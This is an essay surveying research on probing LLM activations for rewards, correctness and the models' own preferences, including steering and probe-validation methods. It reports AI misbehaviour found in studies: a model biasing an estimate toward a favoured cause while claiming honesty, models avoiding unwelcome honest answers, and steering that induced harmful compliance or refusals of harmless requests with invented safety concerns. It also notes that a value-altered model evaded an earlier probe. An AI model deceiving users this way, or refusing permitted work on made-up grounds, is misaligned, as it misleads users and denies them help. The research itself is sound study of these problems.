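In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first checked how easily a linear method could detect correct reasoning. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations over each solution to a problem from the MATH dataset, compressed the average to 50 numbers and fitted a linear classifier. It was right about 80% of the time at every layer. Some of that accuracy may come from detecting hard problems rather than correct reasoning.

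Their scorer, SWIFT, uses more of the available information. For each token t, it joins the activations from all layers into one long list and computes two weighted sums from it. One is a reward rₜ. The other goes through a logistic function to give a gate gₜ between 0 and 1, which determines how much the token counts. The answer's score is

R = Σₜ gₜrₜ / Σₜ gₜ

If one token has a reward of 2 and a gate of 0.9, and another has a reward of −1 and a gate of 0.1, the score is 1.7. This scoring method closely resembles attention pooling. On Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 weights, while the reward models that Guo and colleagues compared it with have 7 to 13 billion.

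Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight answers to each, and tested it on 500 more. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 47.2% with one answer to 62.6% when SWIFT chose from 64. The strongest of six public reward models reached 53.4%. But SWIFT had an advantage because it had trained on the same model's answers to the same kind of question. A fairer comparison is with a public reward model that they fine-tuned on their own data. Averaged over three language models and three values of N (the number of answers to choose from), SWIFT beat it by 57.5% to 51.1% on MATH and by 71.7% to 63.7% on code comprehension, but only by 89.0% to 88.4% on the school word problems of GSM8K.

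Some of the public reward models did worse when they had more answers to choose from. When choosing among Llama-3.2-3B's answers to GSM8K problems, Math-Shepherd-7B picked a correct one 54.8% of the time from 4 candidates and 43.4% of the time from 64. By comparison, a single answer was correct 53.0% of the time. A larger pool contains more wrong answers that a flawed scorer overrates. SWIFT mostly kept improving as the pool grew, but on MATH with the same Llama model, its accuracy fell from 54.6% with 16 answers to 53.6% with 64.

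SWIFT can also run on fewer activations. A version that used only four of Llama-3.1-8B's layers averaged 74.5% across three mathematics datasets, compared with 74.6% for the full version. However, each language model needs its own SWIFT, and the user needs access to the model's activations or at least its raw scores for possible next tokens.

### Safety, truthfulness and models as judges

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts which of two replies is safer or more truthful, using only about 1,000 labelled examples per dataset. It uses a sparse autoencoder to pick out 256 features in the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. Half are active more often on preferred replies and half on rejected ones. SparseRM measures how far a reply's last activation lies along each feature's direction in activation space, and a small neural network turns these measurements into a score.

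SparseRM chose the right reply in 94.4% of pairs from a safety dataset, 90.2% from a set of adversarial prompts and 93.6% from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The sparse autoencoder contributed little to this accuracy. Random directions gave 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%, and a network that took the whole activation as input did as well as SparseRM or slightly better. Liu and colleagues argue that the selected features generalize better to new text, but the difference they rely on is small. When they used each scorer to filter a model's training data, the resulting model's safety accuracy was 79.9% with SparseRM, 78.7% with the whole-activation scorer and 78.1% with no filter.

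The choice of loss also mattered here. Training on pairs of replies, with a penalty unless the preferred reply scored higher by a set margin, gave the 94.4% on the safety data. Training on replies labelled separately as good or bad gave 85.7%.

Developers also use language models as judges, by showing a model two texts and asking which is better. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, took the verdict from the judge's activations instead of its reply. They ran each prompt twice, ending it once with the statement that Choice 1 is better and once with the statement that Choice 2 is, and saved the activation at the final token. From each activation they subtracted the average for prompts with the same ending, which removes the difference between the tokens "1" and "2" themselves. They then subtracted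 one result from the other and fitted a logistic regression to these differences. A second version instead uses the direction along which the differences vary most, which requires no labels.

Both versions agreed with people better than the judge's own replies did. They reached an F1 score of about 0.8 on a set of chatbot answers labelled by majority vote of human raters, who agreed with one another about 80% of the time. F1 combines the share of a detector's positive calls that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1. With 5,000 labelled examples per dataset, the probes also beat fine-tuned versions of the same Gemma 2 models on text quality and common-sense reasoning. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake the probes with enough labels.

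### A much weaker result for general preferences

Kirin tested a broader target, which reply people prefer in ordinary conversation, and found only a faint signal. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, is a looped transformer that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The data came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies. A linear probe trained on 32,000 pairs picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs. Always picking the longer reply was correct for 51.8% of pairs, and a regression on differences in length and activation size was correct for 52.9%, so the probe was detecting more than length.

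In an earlier version of the study, a linear probe on the difference between two replies' activations scored 84.5%, while a probe that labelled replies one at a time scored 21.75%, well below chance. Kirin concluded that the model mainly represented a comparison between the replies rather than the quality of each. The November 2026 version withdraws the evidence for this claim.

Both figures came from leakage. Each pair supplied two rows of data, h_chosen − h_rejected and its exact negative, and a random split put many rows in the test set and their negatives in the training set. For the single-reply probe, 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. This probe learned features of the conversation and gave the test reply its partner's label, which was always the wrong one.

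A larger nonlinear network had scored 95.2% for another reason. Kirin had always shown it the preferred reply first, and in 75.8% of pairs it picked whichever reply came first. When Kirin averaged its scores over both orders, it got 64.7%. In the second version of the study, the probe's score was too low instead. In 615 of the 8,000 pairs, cutting off the end of long conversations removed the only text that differed, and another 34 pairs were identical to begin with. The evaluation counted all 649 as errors, which lowered the probe's score to 56.5%.

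With these faults fixed, the probe trained on differences scored 61.5% and the one trained on single replies scored 60.8% at ranking the same pairs. The gap is within the margin of error. But even a large gap could not have shown that preference is relational, because for any two replies A and B

w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B

A linear probe on the difference is therefore equivalent to scoring each reply and subtracting one score from the other. The two probes differ only in how training chooses w. Truly relational preferences, which Kirin compares to rock-paper-scissors, could run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of scores can reproduce such a circle, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. A linear probe will miss any such pattern, even if the model represents it.

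Kirin therefore compared two small nonlinear networks. One scored each reply separately and got 64.9%. The other read both replies together, so its score could depend on how they relate, and it got 65.6%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, which is inconclusive under the rule Kirin had set in advance. Reading the replies together showed no advantage in two further comparisons, one using all four loops and one using another version of the model.

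A weak ranking can still be useful when there are many replies to choose from. Li and colleagues trained a probe on 40,067 preference pairs, some of them from the same Anthropic data, and used it to choose among 48 replies by LLaMA-7B. GPT-4 compared each chosen reply with the one that people had preferred in the dataset. Choosing with the probe raised the model's win rate from 37.9% to 50.1%, compared with 45.0% for DPO, a standard way of fine-tuning on preferences. Most of the probe's gain came from the first five or so replies. A perfect selector would have won 91.6% of the time.

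### Why correctness may be easier to read than taste

Part of the difference probably lies in the labels, because people disagree about which reply they prefer more than about whether a mathematics answer is correct. Suppose, hypothetically, that 25% of the labels in a dataset go against the majority preference. A probe that agrees with the majority on 80% of pairs will then match only 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the labels, so its measured accuracy understates how well it predicts the majority view. Even a perfect predictor of that view would score 75%. Kirin notes that the HH-RLHF labels are noisy.

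Maiya and colleagues provide the clearest comparison because they keep the model and method fixed. They fitted label-free probes to Llama 3.1 70B on each of six datasets and tested them on the other five. On the three datasets where people had rated the quality of summaries and stories, F1 was between 0.70 and 0.77. The other three datasets test common sense. F1 was 0.98 or 0.99 for picking the sensible ending to a short story, 0.95 for questions about how events unfold in time, and 0.78 for questions about causes and the order of events. Maiya and colleagues suggest that tasks with an objective answer are easier to learn in pretraining, but the 0.78 shows that probes don't always score highly on such tasks.

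Labels also helped more on the text-quality tasks. That makes sense if the model already has a prominent direction for "the better answer", while a probe has to learn the raters' particular tastes from their ratings.

Another possible reason is that a model has more use for information about correctness than about which of two replies an unknown annotator would choose. While a model is solving a problem, whether its approach is working affects what it should write next. It may also matter that Guo and colleagues' scorer read answers as the model wrote them, whereas Kirin's model was reading replies from other systems. No experiment has separated these explanations.

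I don't think the 61.5% shows that human preferences are always hard to predict. Maiya and colleagues got about 0.8 on chatbot answers with larger models, majority votes instead of single opinions, and a prompt that asked for a comparison. SparseRM's results of over 90% also come partly from human preferences, but which reply is safer is a much narrower question than which reply someone likes.

### Expected success before the answer is finished

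Best-of-N compares only complete answers. A probe that estimates the value of an unfinished answer (the model's chance of success from that point) could let developers stop a failing attempt early. Suppose a model succeeds in 4 of 10 continuations from the middle of a solution, and in 7 of 10 after it has written the next paragraph. The value has risen by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.7. Researchers call this change the temporal-difference (TD) error.

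A TD error is an error in the earlier prediction. A value of 0.4 is an average over all the paragraphs the model might write next, so their TD errors average to zero if later success isn't discounted. A positive TD error means the step turned out better than expected.

Xu and colleagues trained one small neural network to predict value and another to predict TD error. Training the value probe requires only finished answers marked right or wrong. The probe is trained to make each prediction close to the next, and the last close to the final result. If it predicts 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 at three points in a correct answer, which counts as 1, the errors are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4, and the loss is the sum of their squares, 0.26. Xu and colleagues preferred this to predicting the final result directly at each point because direct prediction would let the probe rely on fixed features of the question.

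Before the model has written anything, the value probe is only moderately accurate. Across four models and two datasets, it predicted whether the answer would be correct with an average AUROC of 0.67. A linear probe on the full activation got 0.60, and asking the models how confident they were gave 0.52. Question length alone gave 0.62, and on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, it beat the value probe for one of the four models (0.77 to 0.71). In a separate test at the end of the answer, the value probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

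TD errors are harder to predict. Xu and colleagues kept only steps that changed the value by more than 0.3, which would narrowly exclude the step from 0.4 to 0.7 in the example. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.28 across layers, on a scale where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. With a cut-off of 0.1, the average was 0.15.

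Even so, the predictions improved search. At each paragraph break the model wrote four candidates, and the TD-error probe picked one. Accuracy on MATH500, averaged over three models, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random pick and 67.3% when the model rated its own candidates. The gain over a random pick ranged from 2.3 to 8.3 points. These figures use the probe from the best layer, which may slightly overstate its performance. A probe trained on MATH500 also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 90.7% to 94.4%.

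### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

To find where in the activation this information lies, Xu and colleagues then ranked the entries by the size of their weights in the value probe, removed the lowest-ranked ones, and measured the probe's AUROC again. The AUROC barely fell even when less than 1% of the entries remained. They call the remaining entries value neurons. They call the corresponding entries for TD error dopamine neurons, because dopamine cells in animal brains respond to rewards that are better or worse than expected. Both kinds of "neurons" are positions in the residual stream, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that they correspond to biological neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported TD-like signals in Llama 3 70B as it learned reinforcement-learning tasks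 from its prompt.

Although 1% of the entries are enough for the prediction, the other 99% may also hold the information, since a model can store the same information in many places. To test whether the value neurons affect the model's answers, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of entries (about 36 of 3,584) to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The unmodified model solved 75.2% of MATH500. Wanda, in the last column, is a standard method for finding the most important parts of a network without using reward.

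| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random entries zeroed | Entries chosen by Wanda zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

The value neurons clearly affect the model's performance, but this may not be because they represent value. Zeroing them in layer 2 also cut GSM8K accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8%, while scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points. Xu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the neurons are specific to reward. However, a mathematics solution takes hundreds of tokens and a recalled fact only a few, so general damage that builds up as the model writes could produce the same pattern.

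Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different entries, and the selected entries overlap with positions where the residual stream has unusually large values. Each layer rescales its input by the input's overall size, so removing a very large entry changes the scale of all the others, whatever that entry represents. To check the second confound, they zeroed entries chosen by four existing methods for finding such outliers. The worst result on MATH500 was 65.8%, far above the 37.0% from zeroing value neurons. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, but they ran the check only in layer 2, where zeroing value neurons did the least damage.

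The value neurons also sit in similar positions in related models. The top 1% in the original Qwen model and the top 1% in a version trained further with reinforcement learning overlap by about 44%, compared with about 1% by chance. This suggests that reinforcement learning did not create them. The overlap does not rule out the objection about large values, because unusually large entries also tend to stay in the same positions across texts.

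## Measuring a model's own preferences

Researchers need a utility for each option before they can train a probe on a model's revealed preferences. A single choice shows only which of two options the model preferred, so they estimate the utilities from thousands of choices.

### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two at a time and had it choose one by replying "A" or "B". The 500 events make 124,750 pairs, so they tested only about 9,000, picking new pairs as results came in.

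The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten with the two events in each order, because models often favour the option in a particular position. Averaging over both orders removes the bias but can hide its size. A model that always answered "A" would pick each event in exactly half of the trials and would look indifferent between them.

The utilities come from a Thurstonian model, which gives each event x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x):

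P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1.0 and a coffee mug 0.4. The model should pick the parrot 80% of the time if both have a spread of 0.5, and 66% of the time if both have a spread of 1. Fitting means adjusting the averages and spreads until the predicted percentages match the observed ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so a utility of 1.0 in one model can't be meaningfully compared with 1.0 in another.

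Assigning each event a single number, its utility, can reproduce a model's choices only if the model rarely prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles in fewer than 1% of triples for the largest models. Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted 92.0% of its choices on held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that chose at random. In larger models, cycles were rarer and the predictions were more accurate.

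This shows that a single ranking describes the answers well, but it doesn't show where the ranking comes from. A model that ranked events by how cheerful their descriptions sound would also give highly coherent answers.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the average and spread of each event's utility from the model's activations on the event's description. With Llama-3.2-1B, the probe predicted choices barely better than chance. With Llama-3.3-70B, it predicted them almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

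### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that these are stated preferences, because nothing follows from the model's answer. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. Their formula also estimates the position bias directly:

P(picks the first task) = σ(u₁ − u₂ + α)

A model with α = 1 picks the first of two equally good tasks 73% of the time. Several of the 20 models had large biases of this kind.

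Clear preferences remained even with the bias removed. The models chose the short version of a job more often when the job was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. These questions scored 310 points lower on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, enough to lose about 86% of match-ups with otherwise similar questions. More capable models again had more coherent preferences.

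### A probe for task utilities

Gilg and colleagues also studied choices between tasks. Their 6,000 tasks included real requests from chatbot users, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts designed to set one value against another. They fitted and tuned the probe on 5,000 of these and tested it on the other 1,000. The probe reads the activations for one task at a time, without an alternative in the prompt, so it has to predict how much the model generally prefers that task.

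On the test tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities was 0.867 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Qwen-3.5-122B. The Gemma probe therefore accounts for about 75% of the variation in utility.

If a model likes mathematics and dislikes harmful requests, a probe could predict a good deal about its choices just by recognising the topic. To check for this, Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. The correlation fell only to 0.834 on Gemma and 0.872 on Qwen.

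The researchers also trained a probe on embeddings of the tasks from a separate network, a text encoder. This baseline did worse than the probes on both models, and the gap was wider on unseen topics. However, the probe's direction depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. When they refitted everything without one of the five source datasets, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was between 0.705 and 0.959, where 1 means identical.

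### Evaluative and descriptive representations

Gilg and colleagues call a representation evaluative if it encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. A descriptive representation encodes a property of the thing itself. A model might represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive.

On ordinary tasks, a measure of the model's preference is hard to tell apart from a purely descriptive score, because a task's properties and the model's liking for it are correlated. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the task fixed and changing what the model prefers, which should leave a purely descriptive score unchanged.

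In the simplest version, Gilg and colleagues told the model that it adored or hated something, such as cheese, and measured how its choices changed. On tasks about that subject, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in choice at about 0.95. In a harder version, the subject appeared in an unrelated task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese, and the correlation was still 0.86.

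They then gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence so that the character either loved or hated a particular thing. They compared the probe's scores for each of 50 tasks under the two versions. The task matching that thing showed the largest rise in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

In one test, Gilg and colleagues used an "evil" persona, a prompt describing a character who enjoys cruelty. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a benign request on the same topic. For each request, they supplied a prewritten answer that complied and applied the probe at the end of that answer. The numbers below are for Gemma and give the average probe score for the harmful requests minus the average for the benign ones.

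| Persona | Preference probe | Text-encoder baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil | +1.15 | −1.01 |

The probe scores harmful exchanges far below benign ones under the default assistant persona, but above them under the evil persona. This reversal is expected if the probe reads an evaluative representation. A control persona that claims to have inner experiences but isn't cruel narrows the gap without reversing it.

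The contrast with the baseline encoder is less clear than the difference in sign suggests, because the encoder processed the same conversation, including the persona prompt, and its gap shrank by about two thirds. In another test, where the persona prompt told the model to lie, the encoder's scores did change sign. Gilg and colleagues accept that the baseline captures some evaluative structure, since they trained it on the same utilities. The reversal for harmful requests was also clear only on Gemma, and only at the end of the answer. On Qwen, and at the end of the user's request on both models, the gap shrank without changing sign.

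These tests also leave open whose preferences the probe detects. A model playing a cheese-lover might represent cheese as good or represent what a cheese-lover would choose. Gilg and colleagues don't treat the second possibility as a rival explanation, because they think the preferences a model displays may belong to the persona it has adopted.

### How well the probe transfers between personas

Gilg and colleagues measured a new set of utilities under the evil persona and found that they correlated with the default assistant's at −0.146. A probe that predicted only the assistant's preferences would therefore correlate slightly negatively with the evil persona's utilities. The probe trained on the assistant instead reached +0.243 when applied to the evil persona's activations. So some information about preferences carries over, but this correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation,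 which is too little to work out what the evil persona prefers.

They repeated the exercise for seven personas, including a mathematician and a slacker, training a probe on each and testing it on all the others. Every probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the tested persona's utilities than the training persona's utilities did. But the probes were biased towards their training persona. When the assistant was excluded, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 on average with the utilities of its training persona, and at only 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations it was given.

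All of those personas came from prompts. Gilg and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, which put the character in the weights. The assistant's probe then correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the assistant's utilities at +0.05. A new probe trained on the sadist reached 0.71, so its preferences were still readable, though not with the old probe. Other researchers had fine-tuned a set of milder characters into Llama-3.1-8B, and the original Llama model's probe beat the baseline on all of them.

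The sadist result matters for detecting changes in a model's values, because a probe trained before such a change may stop working after it.

### Steering the choice

To test whether the preference direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues put two tasks in one prompt, added the direction to Gemma's activations at one task's tokens, and subtracted it at the other's. They did this at layer 23, with a strength of up to 6% of the average activation size.

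Across 150 pairs of tasks, Gemma picked the steered task about 1% of the time at the most negative setting and about 99% of the time at the most positive. Steering with a random direction of the same size had no effect. The method also worked when one task was harmful and the other benign. The researchers chose the 6% limit after looking at the results, partly because Gemma's writing became less coherent beyond it, so the results at the two extreme settings are exploratory.

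The same direction controlled choices under every prompted persona tested. It could make the evil persona pick a benign task, which counts against the idea that the direction only strengthens obedience to the persona prompt. Adding it to all tokens also raised Gemma's compliance with a set of harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it made Gemma refuse some harmless requests and make up safety concerns to justify the refusals.

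Further experiments tentatively suggest how Gemma makes the choice. Steering on the tasks' tokens works best in layers 17 to 26. By layers 28 to 34, the choice appears to be stored at the token that closes the user's turn. Gilg and colleagues copied the activations at that token from a prompt with the tasks in the opposite order, and in one set of prompts this changed the model's pick 84% of the time. When the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, the pick changed 31% of the time. They infer that the token encodes both which position to pick and which task the model preferred.

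The evidence for a causal role comes only from Gemma. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks on Qwen, steering moved the choice by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities more accurately. Much stronger steering didn't help. Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering along a single direction may be weaker in Qwen because each token passes through only some of the model's parts.

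When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from Gemma's activations entirely, the model made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs. They conclude that the choice is spread over many other directions. However, removing random directions changed more choices than removing the preference direction did, which is odd for a control and makes the experiment hard to interpret.

The paper doesn't claim to have found the only preference direction. After that direction was removed, a new probe trained on what remained was almost as accurate on familiar topics, but its accuracy on unseen topics collapsed. The remaining directions apparently predict preferences only because they carry information about topics.

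### "Good" and "true" on one axis

Gilg and colleagues' probe also separates true statements from false ones, although its training labels came only from choices between tasks. They tested it on everyday factual claims that the models could judge correctly. True claims scored higher than false ones by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82.

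Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found a similar overlap a year earlier in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed each of 175 statements on contested questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, and then found the direction along which its activations varied most. At layer 28, a statement's position along this direction correlated with the model's verdict at 0.89.

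Lu and colleagues found that the direction was useful beyond opinions. They derived a second direction from judgements of whether single words were positive or negative, and a third from judgements of simple facts about alphabetical order. Scores along the opinion direction correlated at 0.964 with scores along the word direction and at 0.995 with scores along the fact direction. They named the direction the valence-assent axis because it seems to combine how good something is with whether the model agrees that it is true.

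The 0.995 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because if true and false statements form two tight clusters, any two directions that separate them will give highly correlated scores, even if the directions are quite different. The steering results are better evidence. Steering along the opinion direction changed how the model classified the tone of news headlines and whether it accepted plain facts. It also changed the reasoning before the answer. When steered to agree that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h".

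A probe that predicts preferences and also separates true statements from false ones could still be measuring preference. A helpful assistant would rather say true things than false ones, and in one of the two formats Gilg and colleagues used, the prompt asks the model to say the statement. When they told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the difference between true and false reversed from +1.9 to −1.84 standard deviations, as we would expect if the probe measured preference. But the probe could also be measuring assent, a general readiness to say yes to a claim, an opinion or a request. That would also explain the reversal, because a liar affirms false claims, and it fits the finding that steering made Gemma comply with harmful requests.

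Until a probe has been tested to separate the two, a high score can mean either that the model favours an outcome or merely that it accepts a statement. Statements that are true but terrible, such as the death toll of an earthquake, could help to tell these apart. A probe that measures how good things are should score them low, while one that measures assent should score them high.

### Do fitted utilities guide behaviour?

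A utility summarises a model's choices between options. It does not establish that the model will work for the options it ranks highly, as people do for things they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models would work for the options they preferred.

They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues did, over outcomes such as saving the lives of people from a given country or members of a given species. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. Then they asked each model to write a competition entry, which was an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language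 models judged which of the two entries was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

If utilities worked as incentives, the high-ranked outcomes should have produced better writing. Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons to check that writing quality could change at all.

| Version A of the prompt | Version B | Share of comparisons won by A |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
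| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the promised outcome made no detectable difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain.

The plea for effort improved the writing, which suggests the models had room to improve. But when the incentive was a high-ranked outcome, the essays won only 48.6% of comparisons with essays from the same prompt without the plea. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing helped.

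A model might also realise that the sponsor is fictional. Harmful outcomes in the same competition prompts did make the writing worse, which is some evidence that the models believed in the sponsor. But safety training could make a model hold back at any mention of bioweapons, whether or not it believes the sponsor is real. The study also did not include the most capable models of its time.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that fitted utilities are not evidence of desires that motivate behaviour, so a disturbing ranking isn't necessarily a safety concern. They add that models may also lack the experiences that would accompany such motivation in humans. Gilg and colleagues are also cautious about welfare, because on some theories evaluative representations are necessary but not sufficient for experiences that feel good or bad, and their experiments don't test whether models have such experiences.

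Other evidence suggests that preferences do affect models' behavior, at least when the output is a kind of choice. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and found that larger models increasingly named the option with the highest utility. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences matched the models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

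Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that models' preferences influenced their answers even when users had asked for neutrality. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, the good cause would receive the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate down to 36 million, while insisting that its answer was honest. Most of the models they tested showed some bias of this kind.

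In that test, Betley and colleagues inferred the values from the same behaviour the values are supposed to explain, and they warn that such attributions can be mistaken. Another of their tests avoids this circularity. They first asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, then separately asked them to pick one of two activities at random for a user. GPT and Gemini models, and some Claude models, more often picked the activity they had rated higher.

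A model's preferences may affect how hard it works as well as which option it picks. In an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Preferences measured in one kind of choice don't always predict choices of another kind. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions and used them to predict moves in the final round of several games, where no later rounds could complicate the decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would take for itself.

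## Testing whether the readout tracks behaviour

A probe that seems to predict a model's behaviour may only have learned to recognise a topic, a telltale word in the prompt or a chance pattern in a small dataset. Researchers use six main kinds of test to rule these out, listed in order of the strength of the claim each supports, weakest first.

| Test | What passing it supports |
|---|---|
| The probe predicts labels on held-out texts | This kind of probe can extract the information from the activations |
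| It beats the majority class, shuffled labels and random directions | The result isn't due to luck, lopsided labels or memorising |
| It beats a predictor that reads only the text | The activations add something to the words |
| It holds on new topics, prompts and models | The result isn't peculiar to the training data |
| Its score changes when behaviour changes | The probe tracks behaviour in the cases tested |
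| Changing activations along its direction changes behaviour | The direction can influence what the model does |

A probe can pass a test near the bottom of the table and fail one near the top, so successful steering doesn't make up for a missing baseline.

### Decoding the labels

Good accuracy on held-out texts may mean very little. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that a mathematics problem with one right answer already determines that answer. Strictly speaking, then, any activation that preserves the question also contains the answer, and a powerful enough probe could learn to work it out. The important question is how much of that work the model has already done, so the result always depends on the kind of probe.

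A chance-level score of about 0.5 AUROC doesn't prove that the information a probe looked for is missing. *Before the Choice* (2026) probed a model's activations for information about where each of two available actions would lead. The first probe failed, and a follow-up showed that its design had made it insensitive to which label was which. A later version could decode the model's choice and its consequences, but found no additional signal about the option not taken. This second failure is more informative because the same probe had worked for the chosen option.

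### Beating the majority class and shuffled labels

In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) measured the cultural values behind language models' choices by giving them everyday dilemmas with two defensible options. They then trained linear probes to predict which option each of four open models would pick. On dilemmas about obedience and emancipation, the probe for Gemma-2-9B was right 96.7% of the time. But Gemma favoured the same side in 90.0% of these dilemmas, so always predicting that side would be right 90.0% of the time without using the activations.

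There were only 60 dilemmas, of which the Gemma probe got 58 right and the constant rule 54. On dilemmas about sacred and secular values, the probe for another model, T-lite, got 56 right (93.3%) against a baseline of 32 (53.3%). The T-lite probe was less accurate but provides much stronger evidence, because it beat its baseline by 24 dilemmas instead of 4. The Gemma probe avoided most of the constant rule's six errors, but six examples of the rarer choice are too few to show how well it would detect others.

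AUROC avoids this problem, because a constant rule scores 0.5 however imbalanced the labels are, but a probe can still score well by chance. Didenko and colleagues chose each probe's layer by the same cross-validated accuracy they report, which favours layers that happened to score well. To see how high a probe can score by chance, a researcher can shuffle the labels among the texts and repeat the whole procedure many times, including the choice of layer. The real score should exceed nearly all the scores from shuffled labels.

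A related test is whether the chosen direction or set of features works better than random directions. The safety scorer of Liu and colleagues, for example, did almost as well with random directions as with features selected for the purpose.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. The probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word from its activation and remembering the tag. They defined

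selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real grammar task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's extra flexibility therefore added only 0.1 points on the real task but more than 21 on the control. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

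Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the model's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

A control task works only if the items it labels recur in the test data with the same labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks as random labels assigned to inputs. If every text gets its own random label, nothing the probe memorises will help on a new text, and its score should fall to chance. In Hewitt and Liang's version, each word keeps its random tag wherever it appears, so memorised tags still apply in new sentences.

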